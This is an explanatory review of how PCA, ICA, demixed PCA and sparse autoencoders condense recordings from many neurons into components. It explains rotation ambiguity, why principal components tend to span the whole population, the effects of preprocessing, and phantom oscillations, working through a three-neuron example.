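# PCA, ICA and demixed PCA for recordings of neural populations, and how sparse autoencoders compare

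## What do these methods do with recordings from many neurons?

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and demixed principal component analysis (demixed PCA) are statistical methods that condense the activity of many neurons into a few signals, which neuroscientists call components. These methods became more necessary as recordings grew, because electrodes and microscopes now follow hundreds of cells at once, too many to usefully inspect one by one. In *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, Cunningham and Yu (2014) asked what scientists can learn from a population of neurons that they can't learn by studying each neuron alone. The sparse autoencoder is a newer, related method. It is an artificial neural network that reconstructs its input from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have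 used it to analyze language models, and *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* applies the idea to the brain.

These methods all start from the same table of numbers and return weights and signals. They differ in the rule for choosing the weights, and that rule determines what a component can mean.

### From spikes to a matrix

A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which an electrode detects directly. Experimenters turn spikes into numbers by dividing time into bins and counting the spikes in each. *Motor cortical output for skilled forelimb movement is selectively distributed*, for instance, used 50-millisecond bins, took the square root of each count, and stacked the bins of all trials into one matrix. Here the data matrix X has a row for each neuron and a column for each time point. Analysts usually subtract each row's mean, so each entry is the neuron's deviation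 from its own average.

Calcium imaging measures spikes less directly. An indicator inside the cell lights up after a spike and fades over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, so each column of the matrix includes some signal left over from earlier columns. Koh, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionality reduction of calcium-imaged neuronal population activity*, simulated such recordings from known underlying signals to test how much this matters. When the signals changed over seconds, the slow decay hardly mattered. When they changed within tens of milliseconds, recovering them well required deconvolution, which undoes the decay but does not recover the exact spikes. Some of the slowness of a component from imaging data may therefore come from the indicator.

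Most experiments consist of trials, which are repeated runs through a task. Task variables are the quantities that the experimenter controls or labels, such as stimulus, decision or reward, and a condition is one combination of their values. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed a typical case in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which was faster. Six possible frequencies for the first vibration and two decisions make 12 conditions. Averaging a neuron's activity at each time point over all trials of one condition gives its trial-averaged firing rate, or peri-stimulus time histogram. The 832 neurons in this dataset were recorded in many separate sessions, so no trial included all of them, and only their averages could be placed side by side in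 one matrix.

Williams and Linderman (2021) point out in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* that averaging across trials removes noise, but also removes events that vary from trial to trial, such as lapses in an animal's attention or changes of mind.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons in higher brain areas usually don't divide neatly into some for the stimulus and others for the decision. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe prefrontal neurons that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. It can be very common. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports that 174 of 331 neurons in the marmoset hippocampus carried information about at least one variable, such as place, view or head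 direction, and 162 of those 174 carried information about more than one. When such a neuron fires faster, the cause may be any of its variables, or several.

Mixing is linear when the effects of the variables add, and nonlinear when the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* tests for this by regressing firing rate on two variables, with and without an interaction term. It is unsettled how much nonlinear mixing there is. *Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* describes it as ubiquitous in the brain, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount in either area.

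Three imaginary neurons with purely linear mixing can show the difficulty. They carry a stimulus s, a decision d, and a shared signal g that raises and lowers the activity of all three together, regardless of the stimulus and decision. Each signal is either +1 or −1. All eight combinations occur equally often, so the signals are independent, and there is no noise. The encoding vectors, which give the effect of one unit of a signal on neurons 1, 2 and 3, are (2, 2, 2) for g, (1, −1, 0) for s and (1, 0, −1) for d. The activity of neuron 1 is therefore 2g + s + d, that of neuron 2 is 2g − s, and that of neuron 3 is 2g − d.

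| g | s | d | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The activities are differences from each neuron's mean rate, so some are negative. The last three columns, transposed, form the data matrix X, with three rows and eight columns. Neuron 1's activity is 0 in two states that differ in all three signals. Neuron 2 does not depend on the decision, but most of its variation comes from g, so anyone who treated it as a stimulus neuron would often be wrong.

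### Components, decoders and encoders

A component is a set of weights over neurons, called the decoder, together with the signal over time that those weights produce. The signal at each time point is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by its weight. A second set of weights, the encoder, rebuilds the neurons' activity from the signal. If X is the activity of N neurons and there are K components, the decoder is a K-by-N matrix D, the signals are S = DX, the encoder is an N-by-K matrix W, and the rebuilt activity is WS. These names follow Kobak and colleagues. Work on autoencoders swaps the two names. In *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023), for example, the encoder turns data into components and the decoder turns components back into data.

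The decoder and encoder can have different weights. In the example, the stimulus s enters the neurons with weights (1, −1, 0). Reading it out with the same weights gives neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which is 2s + d. The shared signal cancels, but the decision signal d remains because neuron 1 also carries it, so reading out s alone requires different weights.

Explained variance measures how much of the recording a set of components reproduces:

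explained variance = 1 − ‖X − WDX‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries, and X has had its row means removed. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The measure also applies to summaries that nobody thinks of as components. A common habit is to select the neurons with significant tuning to a variable, flip the sign of those that respond the opposite way, and average them. That average is a component too, with equal weights on the selected neurons and zero on the rest. When Kobak and colleagues built two such averages from the vibration data, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, the pair explained only 23% of the variance. A reader who saw only those two curves could not have guessed what the neurons were doing.

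A handful of components can do much better than that because neurons vary together. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* notes that, across many brain areas and tasks, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variance. Without some simplifying structure like this, there would be little hope of estimating the correlations between neurons accurately. Williams and Linderman cite a recording of about 1,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, with nearly half a million pairwise correlations to estimate from some 600 trials.

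### Why good reconstruction does not settle the axes

Suppose that K components rebuild the data, so that X = WS. Let R be any invertible K-by-K matrix. Then

X = WS = (WR⁻¹)(RS).

The new signals RS are blends of the old ones, and the new encoder WR⁻¹ undoes the blending, so the rebuilt activity is the same in every entry. The explained variance and any reconstruction errors are therefore also the same.

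This is the rotation ambiguity, named for the case where R only rotates the axes. R can also stretch and skew them, and *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) states the general form, in which R can be any invertible matrix. More data does not remove the ambiguity. For factor analysis, a probabilistic relative of PCA, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) shows that with Gaussian factors every rotation makes the data equally likely.

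In the three-neuron example, we can replace g and s with u = (g + s)/2 and v = (g − s)/2, and keep d. With encoding vectors (3, 1, 2) for u and (1, 3, 2) for v, the new signals and d reproduce every number in the table. But u is +1 when g and s are both +1, −1 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ, so it is neither the shared signal nor the stimulus.

Kanavati and colleagues distinguish four things that reconstruction error leaves open: the sign of a component, its scale, its place in the order, and rotation. Ambiguity in the first three is harmless, since a stimulus component doesn't mislead anyone if its sign is flipped or it comes third in the list. Rotation is a serious problem because it mixes the sources together.

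Reconstruction determines the subspace, which is the set of all activity patterns that combinations of the encoder's columns can produce. This is informative when there are two components for a hundred neurons, because the subspace is then a plane in a hundred-dimensional space. It is uninformative when there are three components for three neurons, because the subspace is the whole space and the neurons themselves, used as components, would also reconstruct the activity perfectly.

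So each method needs a further rule. PCA takes the orthogonal directions along which activity varies most. ICA takes the axes that make the signals as statistically independent as possible. Demixed PCA takes the axes whose signals best match labelled task variables. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary that accounts for the activity at each moment with as few active features as possible. Each rule is an assumption about how signals are arranged in the brain, and a method will usually return components whether or not its assumption holds. Zimnik, An and colleagues point out in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* that there are typically many statistically valid estimates of the underlying signals, and that they are not equally interpretable.

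### Two yardsticks: interpretability and required task structure

The word "interpretable" is more useful when split into properties that a component can be shown to lack, because people often use it to mean little more than that a plot looks familiar.

A component may match a known source, which is easiest to check in simulation. Zimnik and colleagues simulated 50 neurons as random weighted sums of known signals, and their own method, sparse component analysis, recovered the signals while PCA did not. But their method relies on signals being active at partly different times, as the simulated ones were, and a method tends to do better in a simulation that shares its assumptions. Known sources in living tissue are rarer and provide stronger evidence. Williams and Linderman describe work on the salamander retina that used nonnegative matrix factorization, a method that forbids negative weights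 and signals. Its components corresponded to the receptive fields that separate experiments had measured for the cells feeding the recorded neuron.

Kobak and colleagues use a demixing index to measure how far a component tracks a single variable. They divide the component's variance into parts due to the time course common to all conditions, the stimulus, the decision, and the interaction of stimulus and decision. The index is the largest part's share of the total. It runs from 1/4 to 1, and single neurons in the vibration task averaged 0.55. The index covers only labelled variables, so if alertness isn't labelled, it can't show that a component tracks the animal's alertness, even perfectly.

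A signal may involve few neurons, which makes it easier to trace to particular cells. This property, called sparse weights, differs from sparse activity, where the signal is at or near zero most of the time. Sparse weights reduce the variance explained. In whole-brain recordings from worms, *Graphical-model framework for automated annotation of cell identities in dense cellular images* reports that three ordinary principal components captured 70% of the variance and three sparse ones 43%, though the sparse ones were easier to interpret (the first seems to have been the indicator bleaching). A real source also need not have sparse weights, since g reaches every cell in the three-neuron example.

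Testing whether the subspace spanned by the components recurs in new data is different from testing whether the individual axes do. Koh and colleagues left out one neuron at a time, estimated the components from the others, and checked how well these predicted the missing neuron. This tests the subspace well, but it cannot test the axes, because any invertible linear mix of the components gives the same linear prediction. Testing the axes requires fitting the method again on other trials or other animals and checking whether the same signals come back. Even then, as *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (2022) warns, it may be unclear whether a component is part of how the circuit works or only a concise description of its activity.

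Finally, a component may predict the effect of an intervention. If it stands for something the circuit uses, driving the neurons along its encoder should change behaviour in the way its meaning implies. Williams and Linderman suggest doing this with light-controlled stimulation of selected cells, or by perturbing a brain–computer interface. This is the most demanding of the five properties, and the field does not yet test it routinely. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, a survey by Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), lists identifying causal links among the open problems.

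The other criterion is required task structure, meaning whatever the experimenter must label or design before running the analysis. In the three-neuron example, a method that needs only the last three columns of the table requires no task structure. A method that also needs the columns for s and d requires labels, and it may require every combination of their values to occur. Some forms of task structure are less obvious. Zimnik and colleagues point to analyses that first divide each trial into periods, such as preparation and movement, and to others that look for a particular pattern, such as rotation. Both assume something in advance about what the population does.

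PCA and ICA often depend on condition labels even though they don't take them as input. When their input is a matrix of trial averages, the labels were needed to compute those averages. Averaging also requires conditions that repeat. A freely moving animal never does quite the same thing twice, and Williams and Linderman observe that in this setting every moment is in a sense its own condition with a single trial.

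## What does PCA assume, and why do its components tend to span the whole population?

PCA needs only the data matrix. It encodes and decodes with the same weights, so the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and it chooses the weights that reconstruct the matrix with the smallest squared error. The algebra that gives these weights also explains why a principal component rarely involves only a small group of neurons.

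### The loss and its solution

Kobak and colleagues write the error as

L = ‖X − DᵀDX‖².

Here X is the centred data matrix and D is the decoder. The formula doesn't include stimulus, decision or any other labels. The order of the time points doesn't matter either, since shuffling the columns of X gives the same weights.

Let the rows of D have length one and lie at right angles to one another. Pythagoras' theorem then splits the total sum of squares in two:

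‖X‖² = ‖DX‖² + ‖X − DᵀDX‖².

The left side does not depend on D, so the smallest error goes with the largest variance in the signals. For a single component with weights d, written as a column, the variance of the signal is dᵀCd, where C = XXᵀ/T is the covariance matrix of the neurons over T time points. Among all d of length one, the variance is greatest at a vector that satisfies

Cd = λd.

Such a vector is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the signal it reads out. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

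Tying the encoder to the decoder does not increase PCA's squared error. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis, 2015) uses the Eckart–Young theorem to show that no pair of linear maps through K signals, tied or untied, has a smaller squared error than PCA.

The loss alone leaves the rotation of the axes ambiguous, so PCA also requires the signals to be uncorrelated. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis point out that only the principal components have both orthogonal weights and uncorrelated signals. When two eigenvalues are equal, some ambiguity remains, because any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors meets both requirements. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a little noise can rotate the axes by a large angle.

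PCA recovers the sources of the brain's activity if that activity is a sum of sources whose signals are uncorrelated, whose encoding vectors are orthogonal and whose variances all differ. If any of these conditions fails, the components are generally mixtures of sources, still ordered by variance. A high rank doesn't mean a component is important, because its variance could come from a decision, a twitch or the noise of one erratic cell.

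PCA does not determine how many components to keep. Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, describe the usual cutoff, such as 90% of the variance, as arbitrary. One alternative is parallel analysis, which shuffles each neuron's activity separately in time, recomputes the eigenvalues many times, and keeps only those components whose eigenvalues beat the shuffled ones. Another is the participation ratio,

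PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

which is 1 if one component holds all the variance and N if the variance is spread evenly. In simulated recordings with a known number of signals, Altan and colleagues found that most methods gave too high a number when noise was strong. Noise private to each neuron adds variance in every direction, and PCA has no separate term for it.

### PCA on the three neurons

In the three-neuron example, the covariance matrix has rows (6, 3, 3), (3, 5, 4) and (3, 4, 5). The neurons' variances are 6, 5 and 5, which add up to 16. The eigenvectors divide that total as follows.

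| Component | Weights on neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Signal | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 3.46g | 12 | 75% |
| 2 | (2, −1, −1)/√6 | 1.22(s + d) | 3 | 18.75% |
| 3 | (0, −1, 1)/√2 | 0.71(s − d) | 1 | 6.25% |

PCA recovers the shared signal g perfectly, because its encoding vector (2, 2, 2) is perpendicular to those of the stimulus s and the decision d and carries the most variance. PCA fully mixes the stimulus and decision, because their encoding vectors, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), are 60 degrees apart and two perpendicular axes cannot lie along both. Since these vectors are equally long, the second component runs midway between them, and the third is perpendicular to the second. Plotting the second component against either the stimulus or the decision would therefore show tuning of exactly the same size.

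The variance shares are misleading too. Keeping two components retains 93.75% of the variance but loses the difference between the two conditions in which stimulus and decision disagree, because s + d is 0 both when s = +1 and d = −1 and when s = −1 and d = +1. Only the discarded 6.25% distinguishes them. The participation ratio is also low, at 256/154, or about 1.7, although the neurons carry three independent signals.

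The signals s + d and s − d are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, but they are far from independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. PCA does not use this dependence because the covariance matrix does not contain it.

The vibration experiment shows the same mixing on a larger scale. Kobak and colleagues found that six principal components explained 69% of the variance, three times as much as the two averages of selected neurons. Strong changes over time dominated these components, and several depended on both stimulus and decision.

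### Why the weights spread over the population

The equation Cd = λd can also be read one neuron at a time. For neuron i it becomes

dᵢ = cov(xᵢ, signal) / λ,

where xᵢ is the neuron's activity. A neuron's weight is therefore its covariance with the component's own signal, divided by a constant. The weight is zero only if that covariance is exactly zero, and in a finite recording chance alone prevents this. Nothing in the loss favours a zero over a small number. Nor does a zero mean that a neuron is uninvolved. Neuron 1 has zero weight on the third component of the example, yet it carries both s and d. Their contributions to its covariance with s − d cancel.

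This explains why most weights are nonzero, but not why the leading components draw heavily on most of the population. For that, suppose that n neurons all have variance one and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else. Equal weights of 1/√n form an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λ₁ = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

All the other eigenvalues are 1 − ρ. With 100 neurons and a correlation of only 0.05, λ₁ is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A separate group of 10 neurons, correlated with one another at 0.5 and uncorrelated with the rest, has a largest eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. PCA therefore ranks the small group's component second, even though the correlation within that group is ten times as strong. If the larger population had 1,000 neurons, its largest eigenvalue would be 50.95, while the small group's would still be 5.5.

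A global population mode is a component to which most recorded neurons contribute. It need not account for much of the activity. In the population of 100 neurons, PCA ranks the global mode first because every other direction holds less variance, but the mode holds only 5.95% of the variance and the participation ratio is still about 80.

Correlations don't have to be equal for this to happen. If every covariance is positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that the first component has nonzero weights of the same sign on all neurons. With weights dᵢ and covariances Cᵢⱼ, the variance of a signal is the sum of dᵢdⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j. If some weights are positive and others negative, some of these terms are negative, and making all the weights positive increases the sum, so the largest variance requires weights of a single sign. No weight can be zero either, because each neuron has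 a positive covariance with a positively weighted sum of the neurons.

PCA requires its components to be orthogonal. When the first component's weights are all positive, every later component must therefore have both positive and negative weights. These later components set some neurons against others, whether or not the circuit contains any such opposition.

Even a faint correlation with the rest of the population can turn a local component into a population-wide one. Suppose the 10 neurons in the small group, still correlated at 0.5 among themselves, also share the general correlation of 0.05 with the other 100. The first component now has weights of about 0.21 on each neuron in the group and 0.08 on each of the others. The second has weights of about 0.24 on the group and −0.07 on the others, so it subtracts the activity of the other neurons from that of the group. Neither component isolates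 the group. The second comes closest, but the other 100 neurons account for 43% of its squared weight.

When the group was completely uncorrelated with the rest of the population, PCA recovered it, with zero weights on all other neurons. This is the main exception to the tendency of components to span the whole population. Uncorrelated groups give a covariance matrix made of separate blocks, and each block has its own eigenvectors. The blocks must have different eigenvalues, because if two components tie, any blend of them is also a valid component.

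To get components with few nonzero weights, an analyst has to add a constraint to PCA. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis limit each component to at most r of the original variables. They prove that, in the worst case, getting within a fraction ε of the reconstruction error of PCA with K components requires r to be on the order of K/ε. The constraint also means giving up orthogonal weights, uncorrelated signals, or both, and most methods let the signals become correlated.

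Real correlations are neither equal nor all positive. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, imaged about 2,000 small regions across the whole brain of larval zebrafish, each probably containing several neurons. The covariances leaned towards positive values and had a long tail. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, separate the average from the spread with an exact formula:

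PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

In this formula only, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the covariances, and v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, all divided by the mean variance. The equal-correlation model sets v and s to zero and m to ρ. But in 26 recordings from mouse visual cortex, s was much larger than m, and made up more than 90% of their sum during periods of steady activity. In these recordings, the spread of the correlations limits dimensionality more than their average does.

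This weakens the simple model but doesn't refute it. If the deviations from the mean covariance were independent random numbers, their contribution to the largest eigenvalue would grow with √N, while the mean's contribution would grow with N, so even a weak common correlation would dominate in a large enough recording. Real deviations have structure, so a large set of strongly correlated neurons can still produce an eigenvalue comparable to that of the common mode. Dahmen and colleagues also found that m was substantially larger over whole sessions than within steady periods, as expected if changes of state alter the activity of many neurons together.

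### What preprocessing changes

The components depend on what the analyst does to the matrix first, and each common step has a different effect.

Centring subtracts each neuron's mean firing rate. Without it, PCA works on average products of firing rates instead of covariances. These products can't be negative because firing rates can't be, so the first component's weights would all have the same sign even if the neurons fired independently, and they would mostly reflect how fast each neuron fires.

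Z-scoring also divides each neuron's activity by its standard deviation, which replaces covariances with correlations. This prevents the few highly variable neurons that can otherwise dominate the leading components from doing so, but it gives a nearly silent neuron, noise included, as much weight as the busiest one. In the three-neuron example, where the variances are 6, 5 and 5, even this mild rescaling spoils the recovery of g. The first component's signal becomes about 1.5g − 0.06(s + d), and its share of the variance rises slightly, to 75.7%. The choice also affects the whole set of eigenvalues. In zebrafish and mouse recordings, Wang and colleagues found that the curve of ranked eigenvalues changed shape less with the number of neurons sampled when they used covariances than when they used correlations.

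The effect of averaging over trials depends on what g is. If g is alertness, which drifts from trial to trial regardless of the condition, it averages to zero. The neurons' averages are then s + d, −s and −d, and the first principal component is proportional to s + d, with 75% of the remaining variance. If g is a time course, high early in every trial and low late, averaging doesn't change it, and it remains the first principal component. An analyst can remove it by subtracting the mean over all conditions at each time point. In prefrontal recordings, where much of the variance is common to all conditions, this subtraction can completely change the leading components.

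Some analysts subtract the mean over neurons at each time point. In the example this mean is exactly 2g, so the subtraction removes g and nothing else. In real populations the global mode has unequal weights across neurons, so some of it remains. The subtraction also creates correlations. If n neurons are independent and have equal variance, each pair has a correlation of −1/(n − 1) afterwards, which is negligible for a hundred neurons but severe for three.

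### What the leading modes reflect in recordings

In animals that are free to move, the leading component often follows arousal. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that the first principal component of mouse population activity was strongly correlated with pupil size and running speed, and that the leading components showed a clear switch between low and high arousal. *Pan-cortical 2-photon mesoscopic imaging and neurobehavioral alignment in awake, behaving mice* shows that this pattern extends across the lateral cortex. When 5,678 cells are sorted by their weights on the first component, their activity lines up with bouts of walking and whisking.

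A component that spans the population can have both positive and negative weights. During spontaneous behaviour in mice, about 57% of neurons in visual cortex have positive weights on the first component and the rest have negative ones, so activity alternates between two large groups of neurons. Running, whisking and pupil size together account for about half of that component's variance. The groups alternate over several seconds, while fluctuations within a fraction of a second tend to move the activity of nearly all neurons in the same direction.

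Anaesthetised monkeys, which don't run or whisk, have a global mode too. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (Williamson, Cowley and colleagues, 2016) analysed recordings from primary visual cortex made while the animals faced a blank grey screen. It used factor analysis, which separates the variance that neurons share from the variance private to each. In sets of 80 neurons, the dominant mode had mostly same-sign weights and accounted for over 60% of the shared variance. The leading modes changed little when the analysis grew from 20 neurons to 80, so they did not depend on which cells the electrodes happened to record.

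*Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep* reports similar results in a very different part of the brain. In the brainstem of sleeping mice, two principal components explained about 68% of the shared variance, and the firing of individual neurons strongly followed the brain's state.

Movement can dominate neural activity even when an animal performs a task it knows well. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained mice to report which side a light or sound appeared on, and imaged activity across the surface of the cortex. They predicted this activity from three groups of variables: the task, the movements it required, and all other movements recorded by cameras and sensors. They measured each group's unique contribution by scrambling its timing and seeing how much worse the full model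 became.

| Group of variables | Variance predicted alone | Unique contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

These figures come from a regression, not from principal component weights, but they show which signals have enough variance to appear in the leading components of a PCA of single trials. Averaging over trials only partly removes the movement signals. Musall and colleagues found that task variables alone predicted the trial averages almost perfectly, as expected, but that uninstructed movements also predicted a good part of them, because mice tend to fidget at the same moments in each trial. A component of averaged data that looks like a decision may therefore include activity related to the movements that accompany it.

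The size of these effects depends on what the animal is doing. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* analysed mice that were awake but quiet, and found that the visual stimulus accounted for about 30% of the single-trial variance and arousal for only 3.5%. PCA's mathematical tendency to produce components that span the population does not determine which signal those components carry.

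Neurons also differ in their population coupling, the degree to which a cell fires along with its neighbours. Neuroscientists call strongly coupled cells choristers and weakly coupled ones soloists. In visual cortex, this coupling closely matches a neuron's weight in a model with a single shared factor. It also predicts how the cell responds when light stimulates the neurons around it, and it correlates with the number of synapses the cell receives from them. In this case at least, the weights on a global mode reflect something about how the neurons are connected.

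Early evidence suggested that coupling was a fixed trait of each cell. *Population Coupling of V1 and V4 Neurons* found that it varies with cortical state, stimulus and attention in macaques. A cell that is weakly coupled on average (a "soloist") can still be strongly coupled (a "chorister") when the local cortex switches between strong and faint firing. Weights fitted to a whole session average over these changes.

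A neuron with a small weight on the leading component can still be important. Kells, Gautam and colleagues (2019) report in *Strong neuron-to-body coupling implies weak neuron-to-neuron coupling in motor cortex* that the cells most closely tied to the body's movements tend to be least coupled to other cells. Later components don't necessarily isolate such neurons either. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* divided the principal components of activity in mouse visual cortex into three groups and found that every neuron took part in all three. The groups differed in how few cells contributed to a component, with an index of this ranging from 0.42 to 0.57.

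Larger recordings have revealed many smaller dimensions besides the global modes. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes a recording of one million neurons in mice. Half of the neural variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, but the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, and most of the additional ones had no immediate counterpart in the animal's behaviour. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the participation ratio levels off as more neurons are sampled. Both findings can be true, because the participation ratio depends mainly on the large eigenvalues, and a long tail of small ones barely affects it. In the equal-correlation model with ρ = 0.05, it cannot exceed 400, however many neurons are added. An analyst who keeps only the first few components of a very large recording will therefore see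 mostly behavioural state and discard the many fine-grained patterns that the larger recording was needed to detect.

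## Can a single principal component be given a meaning?

Neuroscientists use PCA to support two claims. One is that the leading components together span a useful subspace that contains most of the neurons' shared activity. The other is that each component on its own corresponds to something, such as a memory or a plan to move. The second claim needs more evidence, because a recording can determine the subspace precisely and still leave the directions of the axes within it almost undetermined.

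The first claim has experimental support. Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor through a brain–computer interface, in work that an essay in The Transmitter describes as a breakthrough. The experimenters chose which direction each pattern of neural activity moved the cursor. The monkeys soon learned new mappings that relied on patterns inside the subspace their neurons already used, but struggled with mappings that required patterns outside it. The experimenters estimated this subspace with factor analysis, but any other axes spanning it would have given the same result, so the experiment is not evidence for any particular axis.

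### Why the axes are less secure than the subspace

Take two uncorrelated signals with variances λ₁ and λ₂. In a finite recording their measured covariance is never exactly zero. If it is ε, PCA turns its axes away from the true ones by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂).

With 100 independent samples of roughly Gaussian signals, ε is typically about √(λ₁λ₂)/10. If the variances are 3 and 1, the axes turn by about 5 degrees. If they are 1.1 and 1, the axes turn by about 32 degrees, and each component is a substantial mixture of both signals. The axes stay in the same plane in both cases. Eigenvalues are usually closer together further down the list, so the later components are affected most.

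Neighbouring time bins resemble each other, so a recording of 10,000 bins may contain far fewer independent samples. *Asymptotic theory of principal component analysis for time series data* finds that the share of variance is quite robust to this dependence, but that conclusions about the weights require care. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* notes that the eigenvectors, which contain these weights, were noisier in electrode recordings because those had fewer neurons and shorter sessions.

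In the three-neuron example, an animal's behaviour can produce a tie between eigenvalues without any noise. Suppose the stimulus s and the decision d, previously independent, now have correlation c. The second and third components, which carry s + d and s − d, then have variances 3(1 + c) and 1 − c. At c = −0.5, when s and d agree on a quarter of the trials, both variances are 1.5 and PCA does not determine the axes within the plane of these two components. At c = −0.6, the variances are 1.2 and 1.6, so the components have swapped order. The neurons' encoding vectors have not changed, and both still lie in the plane.

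Orthogonality is a further problem because the true encoding vectors may not be perpendicular, and more data can't fix that. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show that very different datasets can have identical principal components. Their three examples are a single Gaussian blob, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur. The components capture all the structure only in the single blob.

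### Waves without an oscillator

A component can look orderly without reflecting a mechanism. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Max Shinn showed that PCA can return wave-shaped components from data in which nothing oscillates. Smoothness and small shifts in time or space, both common in recordings, are enough to cause this.

If neurons' rates change slowly, the biggest difference among the neurons is that some drift up over the trial while others drift down, so the first signal is a slow slope. The second signal must be uncorrelated with the first, and the smoothest signal that meets this condition goes down and comes back up. Each later signal has to cross zero once more than the one before.

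PCA has an exact solution in the extreme case where a very large number of neurons each follow an independent random walk, with time t running from 0 to 1. After each neuron's mean is subtracted, the signal of component k is proportional to cos(kπt), and its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first three components are half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles of a cosine, with 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the second against the first gives an exact parabola, which could easily be mistaken for the path of a computation. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, even though the neurons are all independent.

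Shifts need only one real signal. Suppose every neuron produces the same brief response f(t), but neuron i produces it with a small delay δᵢ. Then

f(t − δᵢ) ≈ f(t) − δᵢf′(t) + ½δᵢ²f″(t).

PCA turns this single response into several components that resemble f and its derivatives. The first is a hump, the second is a peak followed by a trough, and the third has three lobes. If the hump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the delays have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the second component has about 4.5% as much variance as the first. The first two components trace a loop when plotted against each other. Kobak and colleagues suspected this effect in their vibration data, where the decision components looked like derivatives of one another, and attributed it to slight differences in timing across neurons.

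Shinn's examples include both simulated and real data. The code released as *figures from pca paper* (Shinn, 2024) simulates 1/f noise, which is stronger at lower frequencies. It also uses functional MRI scans, electrode recordings from monkeys, and data from monkeys judging moving dots that Roitman and Shadlen published in 2002.

In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of artificial networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, checked for these features and concluded that the patterns in its own components were too rich to be phantoms. The features suggest phantom oscillations but do not prove them. In 29 recordings from cortex and hippocampus, *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* found that components explaining more variance were slower,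 as its model of a neural circuit predicted. Smooth noise would produce the same order, so the order alone is weak support for the model.

Shinn pointed out that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. Held-out trials are just as smooth as the trials used for fitting, so the same waves describe them well. A more useful control is to run PCA on surrogate data that are as smooth as the recording but contain no oscillation, and to check whether the real components differ from the surrogate ones. Another is to look for the rhythm in single neurons before running PCA.

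Researchers have argued at length over such controls for motor cortex, where population activity appears to rotate during reaching. The usual method, jPCA, first applies PCA and then looks for planes in which the activity rotates. According to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Churchland and colleagues, who reported the rotations, shuffled their data to rule out trivial ones, but later work found that those shuffles could not tell trivial rotations from real ones, and more elaborate shuffles followed. Lebedev and colleagues instead interpreted the activity as a wave travelling across the neurons. The responses would still be shifted, but the shifts would be a real property of the cortex.

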